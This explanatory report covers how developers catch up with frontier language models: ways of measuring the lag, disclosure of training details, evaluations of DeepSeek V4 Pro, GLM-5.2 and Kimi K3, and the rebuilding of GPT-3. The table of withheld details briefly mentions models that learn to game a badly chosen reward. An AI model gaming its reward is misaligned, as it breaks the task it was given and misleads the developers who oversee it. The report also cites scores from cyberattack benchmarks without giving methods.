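# How other developers catch up with frontier language models, and how undisclosed training details affect it

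## What catching up means and what developers withhold

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from very large collections of text and produces new text, such as answers, summaries or computer code. Only a few companies can build the most capable ones. When one of them releases a model with new abilities, other well-funded developers usually match it some months later, often without knowing how the first company trained it. The *frontier* is the highest capability level that any released model has reached at a given date. The *leader* is the developer that first reaches a capability level, a *follower* is a developer that reaches it later, and the *lag* is the time between the two. Companies care about the lag because it limits how long they can charge a premium for a new model. Governments care because it limits how long a dangerous capability stays in the hands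 of a few developers.

### How developers build a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, divides the work into stages. Developers first collect text, much of it from the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a uniform format. In *pre-training*, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm corrects its errors by adjusting its *weights*, or parameters, which are the numbers that set the strength of each connection in the network. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

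*Post-training* then prepares the model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on selected examples, such as good answers to typical questions. In reinforcement learning, they reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. The reward may come from human judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers alternate between post-training and evaluation (running the model on tests) until the results satisfy them. Post-training can also teach a model to write out intermediate steps, a *chain of thought*, before it answers; developers call the result a reasoning model. According to Bengio and colleagues, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used, and less from size alone.

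A follower needs chips, data, know-how and engineers, and some of these are easier to buy than others. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone can crawl the public web, but licensed archives, examples written by experts and records of how customers use a product are harder to get. Know-how covers the many choices that decide whether an expensive training run succeeds. Some of it is published in papers, and engineers take some with them when they change employers. The follower must work out the rest by experiment, which also requires chips. *Training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one model, therefore understates the computation a follower needs. *Research compute* also counts experiments and discarded runs.

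### Replication, catch-up and degrees of openness

*Replication* means deliberately rebuilding a particular model or result by the same method. *Catch-up* means reaching the same capability level by any method. A company that wants the leader's customers needs only catch-up, and it may get there with newer chips, better data or a technique the leader never tried. If a follower equals a secret model on every test, the scores show that it caught up but not how the leader reached that level.

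How much a follower can learn from a released model depends on the form of the release. The developer of a *closed model* withholds the weights (the trained parameters) and offers the model only through its own service. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that turns input text into output text by a hidden procedure. That procedure may involve several models and other components, so an outsider cannot be sure that a single model wrote the answer. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. The same paper's definition also requires a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model. A *fully open model* also comes with its training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

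Closed release is the most common form. Developers of the notable models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2025 chose release through an API, which lets other software send requests to the developer's servers, more often than any other route (Help Net Security, *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, 2026). Fully open release is rare. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that "open" often overstates what a developer has shared, because many such releases leave out the training data or the full code. None of the sixteen notable open releases counted in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Mozilla cites a Swiss public consortium as an example of fuller release, because it published weights, data and training code together.

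### Looking back and looking forward

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and R1 crossed several of the same thresholds on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The lag between the two releases was 130 days, or 4.3 months.

A follower's *backward-looking lag* is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. On the day R1 came out, DeepSeek's backward-looking lag behind o1-preview was 4.3 months. The *forward-looking lag* is how long the follower will need to reach the frontier's current level. Only the backward-looking lag can be measured now, because the forward-looking lag ends with an event that hasn't happened yet. For example, nobody in September 2024 could measure how long DeepSeek would take to match o1-preview, and that remained true until R1 came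 out in January 2025.

The two figures can differ widely. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) calculated both lags for Kimi K3, a large open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. The calculation used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Kimi K3's preliminary score fell between those of two OpenAI models that had appeared 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. On another popular index, Kimi K3 trailed by less than two months, so the choice of index matters a good deal. For the forward-looking figure, scaling01 extended the trend line of Chinese models until it reached the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April 2026. The trend was projected to reach that score in March 2027, eleven months after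 Mythos Preview was announced and nearly eight months after Kimi K3 was.

Mythos Preview does not affect the backward-looking figure, because Kimi K3 scored well below it. A leader can therefore jump far ahead without changing the backward-looking lag. The forward-looking figure reflects the jump, but it depends on assumptions about future chips, talent and how much AI helps research. scaling01 gives a 90% band of 8.7 to 14.4 months from the release of Mythos Preview. The band covers only the statistical uncertainty of the trend line and treats Mythos Preview's score as fixed, although that score was converted from Anthropic's own version of the index.

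The lag between release dates understates a leader's head start if leaders hold finished models back for longer than followers do. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement.

### What a leader can keep back

A developer that releases a model can publish or withhold each part of the recipe separately.

| Detail | What it is | What it would save a follower |
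|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The layout of the network, including whether all of it or only a part runs for each piece of text | Trial runs that compare rival designs |
| Size | The number of parameters | Guesswork about how big a model, and how many chips, the capability needs |
| Data mixture | The sources of the training text and their proportions | Many small training runs on different mixtures, and much of the filtering work |
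| Training compute | The FLOP of the final training run | The risk of budgeting for a run that is far too small or far too large |
| Hyperparameters | Settings that engineers fix before training, such as how strongly each error changes the weights | Searches for good settings, and large runs that fail because of bad ones |
| Reward design | What reinforcement learning rewards, and how the developer checks it | Experiments in which the model learns to game a badly chosen reward |
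| Failed attempts | Methods that the leader tried and dropped | Repeating the same dead ends |
| Raw chain of thought | The full reasoning text, as opposed to a summary | The work of writing worked solutions to train on |

Outsiders can recover some details of how a model was made without the developer's help. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see its architecture and size. But the weights contain no record of failed attempts, and outsiders can infer only a little about the reward design from the finished model.

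There are few public figures on how much money the withheld details are worth. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for hyperparameter searches, $2 million for the final pre-training run, and $2 million for post-training and its experiments. By those figures, a rival that already had the right hyperparameters would have saved $2 million, as much as the final pre-training run cost. Writer, an American company that sells models to businesses, reported a different split, with about $6 million spent on compute and about $1.5 million on research and development. Both models are small, and the split may be different for a model that costs a hundred times as much.

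Unlike the other items, the raw chain of thought is something a follower can train on directly. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it cannot advance the frontier, but it can spread capabilities quickly, even from closed models.

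Once a developer releases a model, it cannot hide that the model's capabilities are achievable. scaling01 lists this as one possible reason Chinese developers have recently improved faster than American ones on some measures, since followers can see from frontier models which direction to work in. A follower that knows a result is possible can keep funding experiments that a pioneer might have abandoned.

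### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored developers on disclosure since 2023, in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (Foundation models are large general-purpose models, including image generators.) The third and latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators concern what goes into a model (data, compute, methods and cost), 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards. Seven companies filled in their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers searched public documents, partly with an AI agent. Two people scored every item independently and agreed in 89.4% of cases, and each company could then contest its scores.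 The scores describe flagship models of May 2025, so they are only indirect evidence about the models of late 2026.

The average score on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 40.69 out of 100, against 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Much of the fall may come from changes to the indicators. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the old ones unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made several others stricter, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* gives the same caveat about the headline numbers. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher. Cases where a company stopped disclosing a particular fact are better evidence of a real decline. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave its training compute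 as 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025, although it still ranked among the top three.

Companies disclose least about what a follower would most like to know. On average, they earned 15% of the points for the properties of their training data, such as its size and its mix of languages and subjects, and 26% for compute. They earned 69% for release practices such as change logs and terms of use. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used for the final training run or the compute including experiments. Only IBM released code that others could use to train the model. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned nothing for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Companies that released open weights did not necessarily disclose much more. DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26.

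Even a high score would not mean that a rival could rebuild the model. No indicator covers failed attempts. The closest any comes to covering reward design is a general indicator on the learning objective of each training stage.

### Reasons for secrecy and for openness

Competition is the most obvious reason to withhold details. The leader paid to learn each item in the table, and rivals could use it for free if the leader published it. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, and Özcan and colleagues add privacy as a legitimate ground. Another motive is avoiding lawsuits. A developer that describes its training data in detail may give evidence to copyright holders, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it left the architecture, size, training compute and data out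 of its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4.

There are two safety arguments for secrecy. The first is that a developer cannot recall weights after release, and users can remove the built-in safeguards by further training, as Özcan and colleagues explain. This is a reason to keep models closed, but not to hide a parameter count. The second is that published training details could help a careless or hostile developer build an equally capable model. This argument covers the items in the table, though its strength depends on how much the details speed followers up. Developers also apply the security argument unevenly. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google have both cited security to justify withholding some items, yet both describe how they protect their weights from theft.

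But outsiders need the code and data to reproduce a model and check its developer's claims. None of the 13 companies disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, so readers cannot tell how much of a high score comes from questions the model had already seen. Openness also lets smaller developers and researchers adapt models they could never afford to train. Özcan and colleagues expect economic gains from this, but they concede that few studies cover open-weight models in particular, and they argue mainly by analogy with open-source software and open science.

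Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends mostly on each company's own choice, since IBM earned all 34 points for what goes into a model while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM's score is weak evidence for this, because no frontier developer needs the recipe for a $10 million model. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose recipes rivals would want, each earned at most 3 of those points. DeepSeek disclosed more about compute than any of the three, giving the hardware and duration of R1's final training run. It was catching up at the time and may have judged that it had less to lose.

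## DeepSeek V4 Pro: one model's lag measured in several ways

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on 24 April 2026. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, it was about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then roughly two months old. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, ran its own tests and found V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier (CAISI, 2026).

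The disagreement seems to come from differences in the choice of tests and the rule for converting scores into months, not from false reporting. CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's tests, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and got the same result. Other analysts made different choices of tests and rules, and their estimates of how far open-weight models trailed in 2026 range from about two months to ten.

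### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Its method comes from item response theory, a branch of educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same table of right and wrong answers. CAISI chose the simplest version, in which each model has one ability number θ and each task has one difficulty number δ. The probability that a model solves a task is

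p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The fitting procedure estimates the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the recorded results. Because it estimates both, CAISI can place two models on one scale even if they were tested on partly different benchmarks. The fit covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and V4 Pro was tested on nine of those benchmarks.

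CAISI scores ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released one day before V4 Pro, scored 1260, and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are even, so GPT-5.5's odds are 14 to 1 and it succeeds about 93% of the time. Opus 4.6, with 999 points, succeeds on the same task about 76% of the time.

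The raw scores are much less uniform than a single ability number suggests. These are six of the nine tests.

| Benchmark | Task | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Advanced school mathematics | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
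| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | Held out | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software tools in another programming language | Held out | 78% | 60% | 44% |

The last two are *held-out benchmarks*, whose questions are not public, so developers cannot easily train on them. CAISI built PortBench. ARC-AGI-2 comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, and a few outside parties may have seen its semi-private questions. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 percentage points on both, but by only six on GPQA.

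Secrecy may not explain all of that. All three models score 90% or more on GPQA, which leaves little room for a gap. V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking challenges, which are public (CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the tasks). The kind of task seems to matter too. CAISI had found something similar when it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. That model scored 89.3% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, almost the same as GPT-5's 89.8%, but only 50.5% on CVE-Bench, a cyber test on which GPT-5 scored 65.6%.

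On each of the harder tests, GPT-5.5's odds of success are less than 14 times V4 Pro's. They are about 4.5 times as high on PortBench and about 2.7 times as high on GPQA. The factor of 14 applies to a single task. A whole benchmark usually includes tasks that both models nearly always solve and others that neither can, which bring the two models' average scores closer together. Some of the variation in the gap between tests also means that a single ability number describes V4 Pro only roughly.

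The measured lag also depends on how the tests are weighted. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. Of the nine tests V4 Pro took, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking challenges each counted for a fifth of the total because each was the only test in its domain, and PortBench counted for a tenth. V4 Pro trailed furthest on these three tests, which together made up half the total, while three mathematics tests on which it did very well shared a fifth. A company that mainly wants a model for mathematics and science could reasonably choose other weights, and would get a shorter lag.

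Because CAISI is an American agency that grades Chinese models, readers may also suspect it of picking tests that favor American ones. CAISI says it committed to its suite in advance and did not select benchmarks by their results. That rules out picking tests after the fact, but the suite could still have been unfair from the start, and outsiders cannot rerun PortBench to check. CAISI's scores are also not directly comparable with other evaluators' scores. Its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower, probably because of different prompts, supporting software and computing budgets, and it averages ARC-AGI-2 differently from the official leaderboard. CAISI controlled the supporting software and budgets within its own tests, so its comparison between models is more reliable than the individual percentages.

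### Four months or six from the same data

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-5 scores 150. V4 Pro did not yet have an ECI score, so the estimate is based on other open-weight models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6.

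Epoch calculated a lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May, then averaged the results. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was "not significantly better" than that model. The lag is the number of days since that date.

To decide whether one model is significantly better than another, Epoch repeatedly draws a new set of benchmark results at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, then refits the index and compares the two models. If the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the draws, Epoch treats it as having plausibly caught up. The threshold is this lenient because ECI scores are quite uncertain. The interval around Kimi K2.6's score, for example, runs from 148 to 159.

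Epoch also measured the average gap in points and found 8, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. The frontier has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a gap of 8 points implies a lag of more than six months rather than four. The lenient rule accounts for nearly all of the difference. Epoch calculates that the lag grows to six months if the open-weight model's best estimate must be strictly higher than that of the model it is catching up with. Rounding can easily explain the rest.

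So the same scores give a lag of four months or six, depending on how sure one wants to be that the follower has caught up. Four months is a fair answer for a company choosing between two models whose scores it can hardly tell apart, while six is more suitable for someone who wants to know when open-weight models probably passed a given level.

The measured lag also depends on a less visible choice, the date from which it is counted. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score slightly above GPT-5's. Counting from GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025 gives a lag of 8.4 months. But the frontier stayed near GPT-5's level for a while, and moved clearly past Kimi K2.6's score by 18 November at the latest, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with 153.5 points. Counting from that date gives five months. Epoch counts from the end of the period in which the old model led. CAISI counted from the beginning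 when it compared V4 Pro with GPT-5, although it also found a lead of roughly eight months when it compared the American and Chinese frontiers over time. Some of the disagreement between the two organisations comes from this difference in start dates.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the lag since January 2023 had averaged 3.5 months, which it reported as about three, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It averaged across capability levels then, but across days for its later estimate of four months. The later figure is well inside the earlier interval, and the two estimates are too uncertain and too different in method to show that the gap widened.

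### Counting thresholds on public and private tests

The threshold method measures lag without an index. It takes one benchmark at a time and sets score levels, usually five percentage points apart. The lag at each level is the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model crossing it. The 4.3-month lag between o1-preview and R1 was measured this way.

About 110 such readings from eight private and nine public benchmarks suggest that in the first half of 2026 the best open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. On both kinds, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

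This is the best evidence that part of the dispute over V4 Pro is about who can see the test questions. Developers may fail to remove public test questions from their training data, or they may keep adjusting a model until its public scores rise. Closed-model developers can do this too, but judging by the figures, open-weight developers seem to do more of it. Epoch AI also finds this explanation plausible and warns that its four-month estimate of the lag may therefore be too low.

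Still, most of the known biases in these measurements make the gap look bigger than it is. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies instead of the developer's own service, and a faulty setup at the host lowers the score. Evaluators also usually test more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to reach a given score first by luck. OpenAI had access to some material from FrontierMath, one of the private mathematics tests, and developers of closed models may have seen ARC-AGI questions when evaluators ran the test on those models. Either could raise closed models' scores.

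The data have other weaknesses, and it is harder to guess which way these skew the results. Developers reported some of the 2023 and 2024 scores themselves. Few benchmarks have scores for every important model, and an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made most of the judgements about whether a missing model would have reached a level sooner. Human reviewers sometimes overruled it, always to include a reading it had excluded.

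A follower that improves in a big jump also looks further behind by this method than by Epoch's, because it crosses several levels at once and each can count, including those that closed models passed long before. Kimi K2.5, for example, closed a gap of about ten months at one ARC-AGI-2 level in January 2026, though it was less than ten months behind the frontier overall. The method therefore measures how long gaps lasted before an open-weight model closed them, which differs slightly from how far today's best open-weight model is behind the frontier.

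CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud machines under its own control, which avoided the hosting problem, and still found a lag of eight months.

### Why Llama 3.1 405B was both 71 days and 16 months behind

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a simpler rule. He used the Progress Index from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis because it keeps models from different years on a common scale, whereas the tests in the company's well-known intelligence index change between versions. For each major open-weight release, he counted the days between the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched or beaten its score and the day the weights became public. R1 comes out 130 days behind, the same as the gap between its release and o1-preview's. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released on 23 July 2024, comes out only 71 days behind.

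Epoch AI had earlier counted the same Llama model as 16 months behind GPT-4. Both figures can be right because they start from different models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Meta needed 16 months to reach its level. Llama came out 71 days after OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Epoch AI later gave these two models nearly equal scores on the ECI, 128.1 for Llama and 128.4 for GPT-4o, compared with 126 for GPT-4. The capability that anyone could download in July 2024 was therefore 71 days old.

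The two answers differ so much because the frontier hardly moved in between. It gained only about two and a half points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, so a tiny difference in score can move the matching date by more than a year. Epoch's lenient rule gives a third answer. Under that rule, Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, so there was no lag until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. DeepSeek-V2, with a score of 125, had already caught up with GPT-4 under the same rule, about 14 months after GPT-4's release.

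A stricter rule puts R1's lag at 8.5 months instead of 4.3. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras, with separate benchmarks for each, because old tests become too easy to tell new models apart. It sets the best result in an era to 100 and averages the tests. On this measure, the first R1 fell 12.1 points short at the start of the reasoning era, and only the updated version of May 2025 closed the gap. The lag is longer under this rule because a follower can match the leader on several tests well before it matches the leader's average.

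The latest era began with models that carry out long tasks on a computer. Cloutier and colleagues found that in this era Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, took six months to pass GPT-5.2. They conclude that catching up takes half as long in each new era. Three eras are limited evidence for that trend, especially because the analysts chose the starting models and the tests for each.

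### From GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and the newer Opus 4.8. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a lag of six months. Cloutier and colleagues found the same lag with other tests. As with V4 Pro, the developer's own comparison gives a much shorter lag than CAISI's.

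The change from eight months to six may not reflect progress by the followers. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro did about equally well on PortBench, scoring 41.7% and 43.8% with margins of error of about five points. GLM-5.2 was better at the hacking challenges (39% against 32%) and slightly better at science. But CAISI also changed its tests. The results for GLM-5.2 leave out abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done badly on ARC-AGI-2, so some of the improvement may come from the new selection of tests. Small details of the setup also affected the results. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

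Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested it together, but only for cyber skills. The main test in UK AISI / CAISI (2026) is ExploitBench, in which a model must turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The American models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

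The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. The overall cyber estimate for Kimi K3 is based only on ExploitBench.

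Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind the frontier on Raschka's index when its weights were released. But its ExploitBench score was below the 41% that CAISI had measured for GPT-5.5, which was already about three months old. A model can lag further behind in one skill than a general index shows, including in cyber, the skill that worries governments most.

Several other groups published estimates, some for particular skills. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* covers a UK AISI study that compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones and put the gap at about six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results from a cyber version of the ECI and a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a calculation by Mozilla, which campaigns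 for open models. Mozilla used data from METR, a research nonprofit that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The table compares their results with those of CAISI and Raschka.

| Published in 2026 | Open-weight model | What the test measures | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | GLM-5.2 | CAISI's whole suite | About 6 months | CAISI |
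| July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber skills | About 4 months | CAISI |
| July | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Performance against closed models (UK AISI) | 4 to 7 months | NDTV |
| September | Best open-weight models | Length of task (Mozilla, from METR data) | About 4.4 months | Tom's Hardware |
| September | Best open-weight models | Furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
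| December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 93 days | Raschka |
| December | Amazon Ergo | Progress Index | 177 days | Raschka |

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model with 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot made the weights public on 4 November, and 93 days by 3 December. This lag grows by one day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so an estimate made just after a release makes the followers look closer than a later one would. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 points and was about three months further behind.

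The amount of progress made in a month also varies. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind overall, and at least four. He thought this was fewer months than before, but that more now happens in each one. If the frontier speeds up and the followers stay the same number of points behind, their lag in months gets shorter.

### Unreleased models and real work

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test, and most count from release dates. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI adds that the leading closed labs do not always release their most capable models. Cloutier and colleagues count 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. For Claude Fable 5, they estimate 114 days, assuming Anthropic finished training the underlying Mythos model in mid-February 2026.

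Delays like these can change the measured lag considerably. Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind Claude Fable 5 when its weights came out. Adding Anthropic's 114-day delay makes the lag 289 days, or more than nine months. That is an upper figure, because any delay between the end of Ergo's training and its release would shorten the lag.

Test scores are also an imperfect guide to how useful a model is at work. Cloutier and colleagues, who work at the research firm SemiAnalysis, still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily use, although Kimi K3 may score higher on the benchmarks they put together. They say this is partly because Anthropic's tools are better. They also point out that developers can raise public scores by training on tasks that closely resemble the tests. thezvi likewise expected Kimi K3 to do better on benchmarks than in practice. These are the impressions of a few experienced users, and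 nobody has yet turned them into a lag in months.

People who want to run a model on their own machines face a longer lag than the usual figures suggest, because those figures mostly compare models that run on large rented or hosted systems. Kimi K3, for example, needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware. In Mozilla's figures, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best one that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below it.

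For a buyer with a limited budget, however, V4 Pro was hardly behind. CAISI looked for American models that were neither significantly more expensive per unit of text than V4 Pro nor significantly worse on public benchmarks, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. It scored 749 points to V4 Pro's 800, and V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks for which CAISI compared costs.

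## GPT-3 and the attempts to rebuild it, 2020 to 2022

The length of a lag does not show how the follower spent that time. Some of the best evidence on this comes from 2020 to 2022, when several groups tried to match or rebuild OpenAI's GPT-3 and a few published unusually full records of their work. The models were far weaker than those of 2026, and leading developers now publish much less than OpenAI did then. But these cases show what a follower has to do even when it knows most of how the original model was built.

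### What OpenAI published

OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and it could often do a new task from a few examples in its prompt. The paper described the network's architecture, the main hyperparameters, the training compute (about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP) and the general sources of the text (web pages, books and Wikipedia). OpenAI withheld the weights, the full dataset and the training code, and offered the model through an API. According to VentureBeat, the volunteer group EleutherAI, which wanted to copy GPT-3, found that some details of the architecture were also missing.

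This release disclosed a lot by today's standards. Other developers knew how big the model was and how much computation it needed, but they had to collect their own text and write or find software that could spread one model over hundreds of chips.

### Seven months or nineteen

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier finished for Rethink Priorities in December 2022, traces what happened after GPT-3. Cottier studied nine models, including GPT-3. He calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it is dense (the whole network runs for each piece of text), learns by predicting the next piece of text, and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. Seven of the nine qualified. The other two were clearly weaker, but he found them interesting for other reasons.

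Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project, mostly on public documents, and consulted about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. Many of his figures are estimates with ranges that span a factor of ten, and he warns that the database behind them is incomplete. The table lists five of the models. The date for the end of GPT-3's training is his guess.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training finished | Published | Weights |
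|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | October 2019 | May 2020 | Withheld |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2020 | December 2021 | Withheld |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 billion | January 2022 | February 2022 | Free to download |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | January 2022 | May 2022 | On request, for researchers |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion | July 2022 | July 2022 | Free to download |

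DeepMind, a Google-owned laboratory in London, was the first to produce a better model, Gopher. Cottier puts its lag at seven months, measured from the GPT-3 paper to the end of Gopher's training. But DeepMind published nothing about Gopher for another year, so the lag between the two papers was 19 months. If OpenAI really finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, the lag between the ends of training was 14 months.

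Meta's OPT-175B came 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier counts it as the first successful replication of GPT-3, and it was the first model of that quality whose weights outsiders could obtain. Meta published only five months after DeepMind, although it finished training 13 months after DeepMind did.

### Building OPT-175B

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta copied most of GPT-3's architecture and hyperparameters and trained its model on 992 Nvidia A100 GPUs. Meta did not have OpenAI's dataset, so it built its own from news stories, books, Reddit threads and parts of the Pile, a public text collection assembled by EleutherAI. It left out some parts of the Pile because they had made a much smaller trial model, with 1.3 billion parameters, less stable.

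The computation would have taken about 33 days if nothing had gone wrong, but it took about two months. Machines kept failing, and the team had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. Each time, engineers paused the training, ran diagnostic tests to find the faulty machines, removed them and resumed from the last saved checkpoint. They estimate that the run restarted automatically another 70 times or more. In all, they replaced more than 100 host machines, close to the 124 that the run used at a time, assuming each host held the usual eight GPUs.

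Training also became unstable. The *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, should fall as training goes on, but several times it shot up and did not come back down. The team could usually recover by restarting from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate, so that each error changed the weights less.

It was hard to know which checkpoint to go back to. The model's calculations used 16-bit numbers, which take up little memory but turn very small values into zero. To prevent this, the software multiplies the loss by a scaling factor and reduces the factor whenever the numbers get too large. Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the loss diverged, the factor tended to fall sharply towards zero and the signals in the network's last layer grew sharply. They therefore restarted from checkpoints where the factor was still at least 1 and after which the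 signals shrank.

They tried other remedies during the run. Limiting the size of each weight update more tightly helped early on. They also switched to a simpler training algorithm, but the model soon stopped improving, so they switched back. Resetting the scaling factor fixed only some of the divergences. A newer version of Nvidia's training software made the run steadier and faster.

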